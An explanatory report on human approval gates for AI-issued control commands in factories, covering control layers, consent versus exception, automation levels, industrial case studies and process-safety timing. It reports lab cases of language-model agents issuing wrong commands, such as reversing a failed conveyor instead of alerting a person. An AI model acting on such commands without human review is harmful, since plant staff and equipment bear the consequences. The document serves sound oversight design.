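# Human approval of AI-generated control commands in real-time manufacturing

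## What is an approval gate, and where in a factory can it sit?

An approval gate is a point in an automated system where a command waits until a person accepts or rejects it. In a factory, these are control commands, which change what equipment does, such as by setting a new target temperature, moving a valve or stopping a line. Conventional software has issued such commands for decades by following rules that engineers wrote. An AI system that learns from data can go wrong in ways no engineer foresaw, which is a major reason to have a person review its commands before they reach the machine. Researchers have run very few experiments on approval gates in factories. Much of the relevant evidence comes from process-plant alarms, aircraft cockpits and software agents, and it only partly applies to production lines.

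### The path of one command

A hypothetical plant paints steel panels and hardens the paint in a gas-fired oven at 180 °C. Humidity in the hall has risen during the morning, and an AI system predicts that the paint on panels now entering the oven will come out soft. It proposes raising the temperature to 186 °C. The control-room operator, acting as supervisor, must accept the proposal before the oven gets any hotter, and the line keeps moving in the meantime.

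The path starts at a thermocouple, a sensor in the oven whose voltage varies with temperature. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the machine's control program many times a second, reads the voltage, compares the result with the set-point (the target value, here 180 °C) and moves the gas valve to close the gap. It does this without AI. A supervisory system one layer up collects the readings and passes them to the AI model, which proposes a new set-point of 186 °C. Without a gate, software would write that value directly to the PLC. With a gate, the software holds the value and asks the supervisor to approve it, showing the present set-point, the proposed one and perhaps a reason on screen. When the supervisor accepts, the software sends the new set-point to the PLC, which opens the valve (the actuator) further, and some time later the thermocouple registers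 a higher temperature.

The oven keeps running while the request waits. The PLC continues to hold it at 180 °C, so the gate delays the change of target without interrupting the control loop. Some panels come out soft during the wait. The readings behind the request also go out of date. If the supervisor accepts after twenty minutes, the plant receives a command that fitted the conditions when the request was made. A careful designer therefore gives each request an expiry time or has the software recheck the conditions before it writes anything to the PLC.

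Nobody reviews what happens after the gate, so the supervisor's approval of 186 °C gives no protection if the valve sticks open. Protection against such faults has to come from an interlock, a fixed automatic device that blocks or stops an unsafe action whatever the controller commands. One example is a cut-out that shuts off the gas above a certain temperature.

### The layers of control and their clocks

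Engineers commonly picture industrial control as a stack of layers called the Purdue model, with sensors and valves at the bottom and business software at the top. In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, sort uses of AI by layer. Small pre-trained models can run inside a PLC, where they detect anomalies or balance loads. Further up, predictive models warn operators of failing equipment or recommend actions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically stay in the business layers.

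Each layer works on a different timescale. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference text on the manufacturing standard of that name, gives response times below one second for PLCs and other automatic controllers. Control Global, a trade publication, gives a range of seconds to shifts for site-wide production systems and shifts to months for business systems. The figures for the other two layers come from the software vendors UMH and Fabrico and deserve less weight.

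| Layer | Equipment | Typical time frame | Source of the time frame | Example of an AI command that a gate could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Microseconds to milliseconds | UMH | None: the devices supply data and carry out commands |
| Local controllers | PLCs | Under a second | OPC Foundation | A shift of load between two motors |
| Supervisory systems | Control-room software and screens | Seconds | Fabrico | A new oven set-point, a line stop |
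| Site-wide systems | Production management, data archives | Seconds to shifts | Control Global | A changed recipe or order of batches |
| Business systems | Planning, stock, purchasing | Shifts to months | Control Global | A new production schedule |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and publishers disagree even about those. *ISA-95 Framework*, a one-minute summary of the same standard, gives the timescale for monitoring and control as minutes and hours, while the OPC Foundation gives it as fractions of a second. Perhaps the first describes the work of people monitoring the process and the second describes the controller's response. Publishers also number the levels differently. CISA and ASD's ACSC place PLCs at Level 1 and the OPC Foundation places them at Level 2, so naming the equipment is safer than citing a level number.

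A PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes 1,000 cycles in the ten seconds a supervisor might spend looking at a screen, so nobody can approve its valve movements one by one. A person can instead approve the program that produces those movements, or the limits they must stay within. In the business layers, a wait of several minutes makes little difference, so a gate there resembles an ordinary sign-off. Most of the hard cases are in between, in the supervisory layer and the faster site-wide systems.

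A layer's typical timescale gives only a first estimate of how long an approval gate can hold a command. The time available runs from when the process needs the command to when the command would come too late to prevent the loss. The same supervisory system can issue a new oven set-point that may be able to wait for minutes and an urgent line stop that may be too late after a second or two.

### Commands, set-points, programs and recommendations

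A direct command, such as closing a valve or stopping a conveyor, makes a device act immediately. The supervisor judges a single action against the current state of the plant, and often cannot undo it. A set-point change, such as the move to 186 °C, gives the PLC a new target and leaves it to operate the equipment. In an oven, the effect builds up gradually, the supervisor can restore the old value, and simple numerical limits will catch the largest errors. The supervisor still has to judge whether the new target suits the product, which takes knowledge of the process more than quick reactions.

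A change to the control program is a much bigger thing to approve because it alters how the PLC will respond to every later situation, including rare ones. A mistake may therefore stay hidden for months. No one can judge such a change by glancing at a screen during production, so the gate has to be an engineering review, with a trial on a simulated or spare controller before the new program reaches the machine. Where AI updates control logic on a running plant, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to create points where a person steps in.

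If the AI system only displays a recommendation, such as "consider 186 °C", nothing changes until the supervisor enters the new value by hand, so doing nothing amounts to a refusal. A plant that only displays recommendations therefore has a kind of approval gate, even though it never built one. The gate is weaker than it looks if the supervisor types in whatever number appears, because the only difference between a recommendation and a held command is then a few keystrokes.

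### Consent and exception

Approval gates differ in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. Under approval by consent, a command runs only if the supervisor approves it, so the oven stays at 180 °C for as long as the supervisor is busy elsewhere. Under approval by exception, the command runs unless the supervisor stops it, sometimes after a fixed wait. For example, the system might show a two-minute countdown on the screen and then raise the temperature.

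Aviation researchers have studied the same pair under the names management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and pilots most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. The survey recorded what pilots preferred, which may not be what works best, and a cockpit crew looks after one aircraft, while a factory supervisor may look after several lines. Still, a similar shift is plausible in a control room, because giving consent is most burdensome when the supervisor is busiest.

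Requiring a person to approve a command does not guarantee that the approval is informed. *Management by consent in human-machine systems: When and why it breaks down* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected pilots' decisions about goals and actions proposed by automation. In the study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios and judged these proposals.

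Management by exception raises a different problem, knowing when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined proposals to give aircraft more freedom over their own flight paths and make the air traffic controller a manager of exceptions. They call the result a dilemma. An oven supervisor faces a similar one, because cancelling the change early means acting on little evidence that anything is wrong, but by the time the evidence is clear, the panels may already have burnt.

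Writers on AI more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), describes the person in the loop as someone the system needs in order to function, for instance to authorise its actions. The person on the loop monitors the system and may intervene. These roles correspond roughly to consent and exception, respectively. However, "human in the loop" also covers people who label training data or correct a model long before it issues any command, and a person on the loop may be unable to act until the command has already run.

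In *On the Loop*, a column in a gear-industry magazine, Fagan (2022) expects faster automation to move more people from being in the loop to being on the loop, and doubts that people on the loop will be able to pause, question and stop a machine. The column is opinion and reports no measurements of its own, but the time frames of the lower control layers support at least its point about speed.

### The scales of automation

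Engineers have a standard ten-level scale for placing such arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the levels in more general terms. The later version, paraphrased and applied to the oven, is as follows.

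| Level | Division of work | At the oven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The supervisor picks and enters a temperature |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The screen lists every permitted setting |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three settings |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen shows 186 °C and the supervisor enters it |
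| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval by consent |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Approval by exception, with a fixed wait |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The supervisor learns of the change and can reverse it |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The supervisor has to look for the change |
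| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | Some changes never reach the screen |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The supervisor has no part in the matter |

An approval gate in the strict sense exists only at level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead if the person doesn't respond. The wording of level 6 also changed between the two papers, in a way that matters a great deal for a fast production line. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while in the 2000 version it allows a restricted time for a veto.

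Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own degree of automation. This division matters more for gates than the exact number of levels. At the oven, sensors gather the data, the model analyses them, and the gate brings in the supervisor only for the decision. If a faulty humidity sensor has misled the model, the same false reading will probably appear on the supervisor's screen as the reason for the request, and the request will look sound. To catch the error, the supervisor needs other evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor or a look at the panels.

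Researchers dispute how well the scales describe real operators. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not capture what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. The levels are good for naming a design but are a poor basis for predicting how many wrong commands a supervisor will catch.

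### What a gate is for, and what it costs

An approval gate is meant to catch errors before they reach the machine. It also lets the supervisor use information that may be missing from the model's data, such as that a fitter replaced a burner nozzle this morning or that thicker panels will arrive after lunch. A gate also fixes responsibility, because the log records who accepted each command and when. A supervisor who accepts every request still creates this record but catches no errors and adds no information, so managers who look only at the log could mistake the approvals for oversight.

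Approval gates also have drawbacks, namely delay, workload and fading attention. Delay is the most obvious, because the process keeps running on the old command while the request waits. Workload grows with the number of requests. At 30 seconds each, 40 requests an hour take up 20 minutes of the approver's time, and that person also has to deal with alarms, colleagues and a production target.

Fading attention is harder to see, and it can set in when the work is light. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial processes, argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The same can happen at an approval gate. As the AI system improves, fewer of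 its requests should be rejected, so the supervisor gets less practice at recognising those that should.

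## Which AI systems issue control commands today?

AI systems already run a few industrial processes without anyone approving each command. The best-documented cases are chemical plants and large cooling systems, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the technology. The systems differ in how they choose a command. An optimiser predicts the result of each possible setting and picks the best. A reinforcement-learning controller has learned by trial and error, often in a simulator, which action works best in each state of the plant. A language-model agent reads a text description of the situation and picks one of the functions that engineers have written for it. Optimisers and reinforcement-learning controllers run real equipment every day, while the published tests of language-model agents come mainly from laboratories.

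### Optimisers that move set-points

Google's data centre cooling system is outside manufacturing but relevant here because the company removed a human approval step and explained why. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, and operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. By August 2018, the system was sending commands directly to the cooling plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software collects readings from thousands of sensors, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies a set of safety constraints. The local control system then checks the commands against its own limits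 before carrying them out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time but do not approve individual commands.

The operators prompted the change by telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), a Google operator said that automation had allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes, but he did not quantify the mistakes. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. That figure is relative to the plant's past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of it.

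*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later and better test. A similar AI system sent set-points to the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, it alternated days with the existing rule-based controller, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These results are more trustworthy than the 30% figure but do not refute it, because the sites differ from Google's data centres. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the rule-based controller.

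Every five minutes, this system generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 rules on permitted actions. A group of neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 monitored conditions. The software discarded a candidate if μ + ασ for any condition went past its limit, where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, and α sets the degree of caution. From the remaining candidates, it normally chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy, so it could pass over a candidate with a slightly lower average prediction for one on which the networks agreed more closely. On some steps, however, it deliberately tried a less certain candidate to gather data. A request for a supervisor to approve one of those commands would need to make clear that it was an experiment.

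Luo and colleagues also found that testing such systems on past records can mislead. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its data. Networks trained on that data could predict energy use well without using the settings, which made them useless for choosing a setting. The engineers had to write separate tests that changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted effect made physical sense. A model's accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence that its commands are good.

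Experts disagree about whether to call these systems reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two buildings but leaves out Google's data centres, because no public primary source shows that they use more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues call the two algorithms similar. The label matters little for the design of an approval gate, because the building system outputs a set-point, like the 186 °C at the paint oven.

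### Reinforcement learning that moves valves

An AI system controls two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automatic control had not managed to do. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, built a simulator of the column from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. The algorithm sets the valves directly instead of giving a target to another controller, so a wrong command passes through fewer steps before it affects the column.

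Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, on the steps that led to direct AI control. Engineers first reviewed the model's behaviour and trained it further if its actions were hard to explain. For the next six months, operators read the AI's proposals and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system, so each proposed change needed an operator's approval. Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of AI control. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Sakura, and during the first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

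Sakura's account agrees with Yokogawa's, but he spoke at Yokogawa's user conference and Yokogawa sponsored the article. Yokogawa (2022) also notes that Japan's economy ministry selected the project for an industrial-safety subsidy, which shows official interest but not that anyone checked the results. The four years of use are fairly convincing evidence that the controller works, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a troublesome one on a working column that long, but the 40% figure comes only from the two companies.

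In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. None of them took over, so the record of 35 days without a takeover partly reflects their restraint. If the AI's commands had needed approval, operators would have rejected some of the ones they doubted, perhaps including good ones.

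ENEOS Corporation, from the same group, has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. ENEOS (2023) reported that an AI system had operated a butadiene unit continuously since January 2023, after tests in which it adjusted nine valves at once. A second system has run a crude-oil distillation unit since January 2024, adjusting 13 valves and monitoring 24 key factors (ENEOS, 2024). The company says both systems outperform manual operation, but its announcements do not include the size of the improvement, the learning method or how often the systems act. The project is therefore evidence of little more than the existence of unattended valve control.

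### Language-model agents and their error rates

Researchers have begun to connect large language models to machine controllers, although plants normally keep these models in higher-level business systems. The model outputs the name of a function and its inputs, such as "adjust motor speed, −10", and ordinary software carries it out. The list of available functions limits what the model can do, but it can still pick the wrong function or the wrong number.

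*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on a real Siemens PLC with four adjustable values, including a motor speed and a temperature. Each model received 50 typed instructions and could read a value, overwrite it or adjust it by a given amount. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano carried out 96% of the instructions correctly, GPT-5 mini 98%, and two models with freely downloadable weights 90%. Most errors were missing minus signs. For example, when told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10. A numerical limit would not block that mistake if the new speed stayed within the permitted range, but a person comparing the instruction with the command could spot it.

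In total, 15 of the 250 instructions failed. In one of the 15, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation. The scoring counted any such question as an error, though a designer of approval gates might well prefer it to a guess. The failure rate also depends on the instructions, many of which changed several values at once. If a production system made errors at GPT-5's rate of 4%, a supervisor reviewing 40 requests an hour would see between one and two wrong ones each hour.

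In that experiment, the user had already decided what should happen and the model only had to translate that decision. Xia's Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), tested the harder task of deciding what to do next. The agents observed events from a laboratory production system in 100 test cases, and Xia compared each command with a reference answer. Without extra training, GPT-4o matched the reference in 81% of cases. It got every routine case right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

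One of the wrong answers concerned a conveyor that had failed to move forward. The agent ordered it into reverse, explaining that this might clear a jam, when it should have alerted a person. Human raters gave the explanation three out of five, and a supervisor reading it in an approval request could easily find it sensible too.

Additional training on recorded pairs of events and commands raised GPT-4o to 100%, including on exceptions, and three of the other four models to between 95% and 97%. Xia says this result depends on representative training data. Factory exceptions often have no recorded precedent, so GPT-4o may not reach 100% on a new kind of fault. People monitored the laboratory equipment throughout, and Xia concludes that people should continue to oversee the agents' decisions.

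*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) puts more checks between the model and the equipment. In one experiment, the model had to find a permitted route through an abstract diagram of up to 25 states, from a faulty state to normal operation. Software tested each proposed step and sent invalid plans back with an explanation. GPT-4o's first plan was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the diagram's size, and it always found a valid plan within five retries. The experiment involved no physical process, and the diagram's rules were complete and known, which is rarely true of a plant.

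Their second experiment used two small laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it, and a simulated copy. The model proposed power levels, and checks tested whether these would bring the average temperature closer to the target and stay within the permitted power. After a fixed number of attempts, the software sent the best command available to the heaters. A retry limit therefore works as approval by exception unless the designer makes the system stop and hold. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the control as similar to that of a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry, but in their measurements GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large in the simulation.

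Models can also write the PLC program that will later issue the commands. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran such programs in a simulated plant with moving devices and workpieces. GPT-5.5, given one attempt and no feedback, succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but 24.5% of the hard ones, where independent jobs shared equipment. Among cases whose GPT-5.5 programs passed a first check of their format and their inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. In one example of such a fault, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift, which leaves the workpiece behind whenever the gripper is slow. Another program passed the automatic tests written for it because the program and the tests were based on the same misreading of a sensor, so an engineer relying on those tests would have approved it.

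| Study | Task | Equipment | Trials | Result | Check before the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Turn an instruction into changed values | Real PLC in a demonstrator | 50 instructions for each of 5 models | 90–98% correct | Three fixed functions |
| Xia | Choose the next command after a series of events | Laboratory system, scored against reference answers | 100 cases for each of 5 models | 29–81% correct before extra training, 45–100% after | Permitted functions, with people monitoring |
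| Vyas and Mercangöz | Hold two heaters at an average temperature | Real heaters and a simulation | 53 timed decisions on the real heaters, 148 in simulation | Larger errors than a PID controller | Temperature and power checks with retries |
| Kim and colleagues | Write a PLC program | Simulation | 473 cases, with three programs per task from each of 6 models | GPT-5.5: 84% of easy and 24.5% of hard cases | Format and input/output check |

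The PLC-programming study used models from 2026, but the models in the other studies are a year or more old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. The performance gap between routine and unusual situations will probably last longer than the percentages, since it also appears in the programming study.

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

The Yokkaichi column has been under routine AI control since 2022, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both Kawasaki systems as being in regular operation. Industrial AI therefore does more than give advice, but these are single units within large sites. ENEOS said in 2024 that it planned to install its systems at other refineries and later sell them, while Sakura's 2026 talk still concerned one column. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they wanted to extend the method to polymerisation, the next stage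 of production, and expected this to be difficult.

Trust seems to be one obstacle. A guideline on AI in plant safety from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA) quotes an AI vendor that struggled to get plant owners to understand how reliable its product was.

Language models have reached the market mainly as assistants for engineers. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) lists chat-based products from the automation suppliers Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R that help people write control programs, and notes that these products lack controlled evaluation data. Kersting and Benndorf's own prototype, demonstrated on a small disc-sorting plant, has four levels of access, from conversation through writing and compiling a program to loading it onto the PLC, which the engineer must explicitly confirm. Vyas and Mercangöz expect language-model agents to advise plants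 on non-critical matters before anyone trusts them with direct control.

The published cases cannot show what percentage of factories use AI control. Companies choose which projects to publicise, and a plant that tried AI control and went back to manual operation has little reason to announce it. The cases show that unattended control is possible on some continuous processes, but not how often attempts fail. They also provide very little evidence about discrete manufacturing, such as assembly or machining, where a wrong command can cause damage in a single movement.

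### How companies dropped the approval step

At both Google and ENEOS Materials, the AI system first gave advice that people carried out by hand, and direct control came later. At Yokkaichi, a simulator and an engineering review preceded the advice. In December 2021, ENEOS announced a two-day autonomous trial at its Kawasaki butadiene unit. After repeated tests, the unit began continuous autonomous operation in January 2023. ENEOS has not described a period in which operators approved each command.

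The most direct evidence for removing a gate would be how many proposals the operators rejected and how many of those rejected proposals were actually wrong. Neither Sakura's account of the six months at Yokkaichi nor Google's account of its advisory system includes these numbers. Google cited the operators' workload and the energy savings. Sakura said the long review had reduced risk and helped operators understand and trust the model, though trust can also grow simply because people get used to a system.

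A successful trial run is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If each of the 35 days at Yokkaichi counts as one trial, the upper limit is 3/35 a day, or about one failure every 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower the limit to about one every 16 months. The 35 days are even weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because days in a chemical plant are not independent, and one spell of mild weather can cover a whole month. The model first ran through a full seasonal temperature swing, about 40 °C, only after operators had stopped entering its settings by hand.

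The remaining safeguards made the step defensible. At Yokkaichi, the AI worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any moment. Google kept similar safeguards and at first confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some of the energy savings. Because both companies had limited what a wrong command could do, they could accept some uncertainty about how often the AI would be wrong.

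## How long does an approval take, and which processes can wait?

An approval can take a few seconds or half an hour, depending mainly on where the supervisor is and how much checking the command needs. Whether a process can wait that long depends on how quickly it goes wrong without the command. At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months typing in the settings the AI recommended for a column whose valves they used to adjust about every 15 minutes. A fast packing line leaves less time for approval, because it fills hundreds of boxes in 15 minutes.

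### The parts of the delay

The delay starts when sensors take the readings a command is based on and ends when the supervisor presses the button. The equipment then takes additional time to respond.

Computation is often the shortest part of an approval. Parikka and Pieters (2025), in *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, timed it for a robot arm that takes spoken orders. A language model running on one graphics card converted each of 50 orders into program code ten times. The average was under 1.5 seconds for most orders and just over 4 seconds for the slowest one that the model got right. Two failed orders took longer because the model produced very long answers. These times exclude speech recognition and come from one small model on one computer. A model that reasons at length before answering could take much longer. The tested model got 11 of the 50 orders wrong, so speed would not have been the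 main obstacle to letting it run unattended.

A notification should cross a plant network in well under a second, but the supervisor may not notice it for some time. This wait is the least predictable part of the delay. A supervisor already looking at the right screen can start reading at once, while one who is on the shop floor, on the phone or working through other requests may take many minutes.

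Control-room sources tend to give time limits for reading and deciding instead of measured times, and the limits differ widely. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated chemical plant that shut down automatically if a participant did not correct a disturbance within two minutes. The participants had a background in control systems, and the instructions for each task had told them what would go wrong and which valve to use. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for responding to a safety alarm, taken from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems. In that time, an operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, possibly with no warning of what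 the problem will be.

An approval request should take less time to handle than an alarm because it comes with a diagnosis and a proposed remedy. However, much of that saving depends on the supervisor trusting the diagnosis. Asking a colleague to check the panels first adds several minutes.

In the simulator study, participants who succeeded looked back and forth between the valve control and a graph of the result, and did so more once they had started to act. This suggests that approving a command differs from manual control, where an operator can make a small move, watch what happens and adjust. A supervisor who can only answer yes or no can't work this way, so they have to do more of the thinking in advance.

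For the paint oven, a fairly ordinary approval might look like this. The times are assumptions for illustration.

| Part of the delay | Oven example | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the command | 2 s | A larger model or a longer answer |
| Notification | 1 s | Systems that exchange data only at intervals |
| Waiting for the supervisor | 60 s | Absence, alarms, other requests |
| Reading | 15 s | Missing context, unclear wording |
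| Deciding | 20 s | A second reading or a phone call |
| Acting | 2 s | Typing the value by hand |
| Total | 100 s | |

A plant can replace these assumptions with its own figures by logging the time at each step. If it logs only the moment of approval, it can't tell whether the supervisor spent 100 seconds thinking or 95 seconds away from the desk, and the two problems need different remedies.

### The time available

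An approval gate is fast enough if it passes this test:

total delay + time the equipment needs to respond < time available

Suppose each panel spends 20 minutes in the oven and needs 186 °C for the last 12. The oven must then reach 186 °C within eight minutes, or 480 seconds, of the prediction. If approval takes 100 seconds and heating the oven by six degrees takes 300, the total is 400 seconds, which leaves 80 seconds to spare. If the supervisor takes three minutes to turn to the request instead of one, the total rises to 520 seconds and the first panels come out soft.

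Where the loss would be a fire, an explosion or a toxic release, engineers use a formal version of the time available, the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow quote the definition in the European standard BS EN 61511. It runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, on the assumption that the protective function does not act. To estimate it, they start from the alarm:

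process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

One of Akintoye and Harrow's examples is a gas compressor in a design for a para-xylene plant. The alarm sounds when the outlet reaches 80 °C, and the maximum allowed temperature is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by a steady 10 °C a minute, the process safety time would be four minutes. That rate is only illustrative, and real rates change as an upset develops, so they checked their estimates in a simulation of the plant. They shut off the compressor's upstream cooling and watched the temperature rise, then did similar tests for high pressure and low liquid level in a distillation column. All three process safety times were well below the 20-to-30-minute minimum, and Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in any of these cases. If the protective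 command needed human approval, the operator would likewise have too little time to respond.

The time available depends heavily on when the clock starts. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from when automatic protection triggers, because nobody may know when the original failure began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a trade publication, uses separate names for the periods measured from these two starting points. If a pump fails at minute 0, the alarm sounds at minute 6 and the damage occurs at minute 10, the standard's definition gives ten minutes, but a supervisor who learns of the failure from the alarm has only four.

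A sensible designer also leaves a margin. Dearden reports a common rule of thumb that automatic protection should respond within half the process safety time. He finds the figure somewhat arbitrary and would base the margin on how much the equipment is likely to slow down as valves stick and sensors foul. When a supervisor approves commands, the margin mostly has to cover variation in how long each answer takes. Suppose that nine requests in ten get an answer within a minute and the tenth takes ten minutes. The average is less than two minutes, but a process that can wait five minutes will suffer a loss one time in ten. The percentage of requests answered in time is therefore more useful than the average.

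### When an operator's response counts as protection

An approval gate can unintentionally make a person part of a plant's safety system. If an AI system detects that a reactor is overheating and proposes opening the cooling valve, but must wait for a supervisor's approval, the reactor's safety depends on how quickly the supervisor responds. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has guidance on the closest established case, an operator responding to an alarm at a hazardous site.

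The main document is HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*. If a company credits an alarm with reducing the risk of a major accident, it has to consider the sensors, the signal to the operator, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the action together, so a good screen cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

HSE then classifies such alarms by how much risk reduction the company claims. A risk reduction factor of 10 means that the arrangement fails no more than one time in ten when the plant needs it. HSE treats an alarm with a claimed factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safety function. If the company claims more, the whole arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system, the same category as automatic shutdown equipment. The definition in EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* likewise includes the operator's action in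 the failure probability.

Few arrangements that rely on a person can claim to reduce risk by much more than a factor of 10. Older HSE guidance on control systems gives one in ten as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. One in a hundred may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring. These are planning figures for responses to alarms, not measurements of how often supervisors approve a wrong command.

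HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends setting alarm levels so that operators can complete a defined response before the situation escalates. HSE's *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021) says that a company relying on an operator's response should have analysed the task to show that people can perform it reliably. The written procedure should give the cause of the alarm, the consequence of doing nothing, the required action and the allowable response time. An approval request could include the same four items, and the supervisor could use the response time to judge whether there is time to investigate.

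The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry, unions and regulators after the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, set similar conditions for tanks that might overflow. Its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, accepts an operator's response as a layer of protection only if there is enough time to stop the fuel transfer safely. The response must also be independent of whatever went wrong, so it does not count if it relies on an alarm from a failed tank gauge or on a valve that has already failed to close. If the alarm runs through the ordinary control system, companies can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. The group also wants companies to check people's performance through exercises and observed tests, much as they test hardware.

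Many approval gates would fail the independence condition, because the request often shows a reading from the same sensor that the AI model used.

In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector says one of his overriding principles as a regulator was that major-hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm. HSE's documents are less strict and allow a company to claim some credit for the operator's response, but the two positions lead to similar designs. A command that prevents serious harm should not wait for approval, and an interlock or automatic shutdown should act first. Restarting the equipment can then require approval, because the plant is already in a safe state and the supervisor has time to check.

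HSE and the Buncefield group wrote for operators who respond to alarms at sites with major hazards, so their conditions apply to AI requests only by analogy. A request to change the oven temperature does not need to meet them, because the worst outcome is a batch of soft paint.

### What delay does to a feedback loop

Dead time, the delay between a control action and its first visible effect, limits how strongly a feedback controller such as the oven's PLC can correct an error. If the thermometer shows no change for 35 seconds after the controller starts adding heat, the controller keeps adding heat for those 35 seconds and the temperature overshoots.

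A tuning rule from Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian process-control researcher, puts a number on this. It sets the controller's gain, which is the size of the correction for a given error:

gain = (1/k) × τ / (τc + θ)

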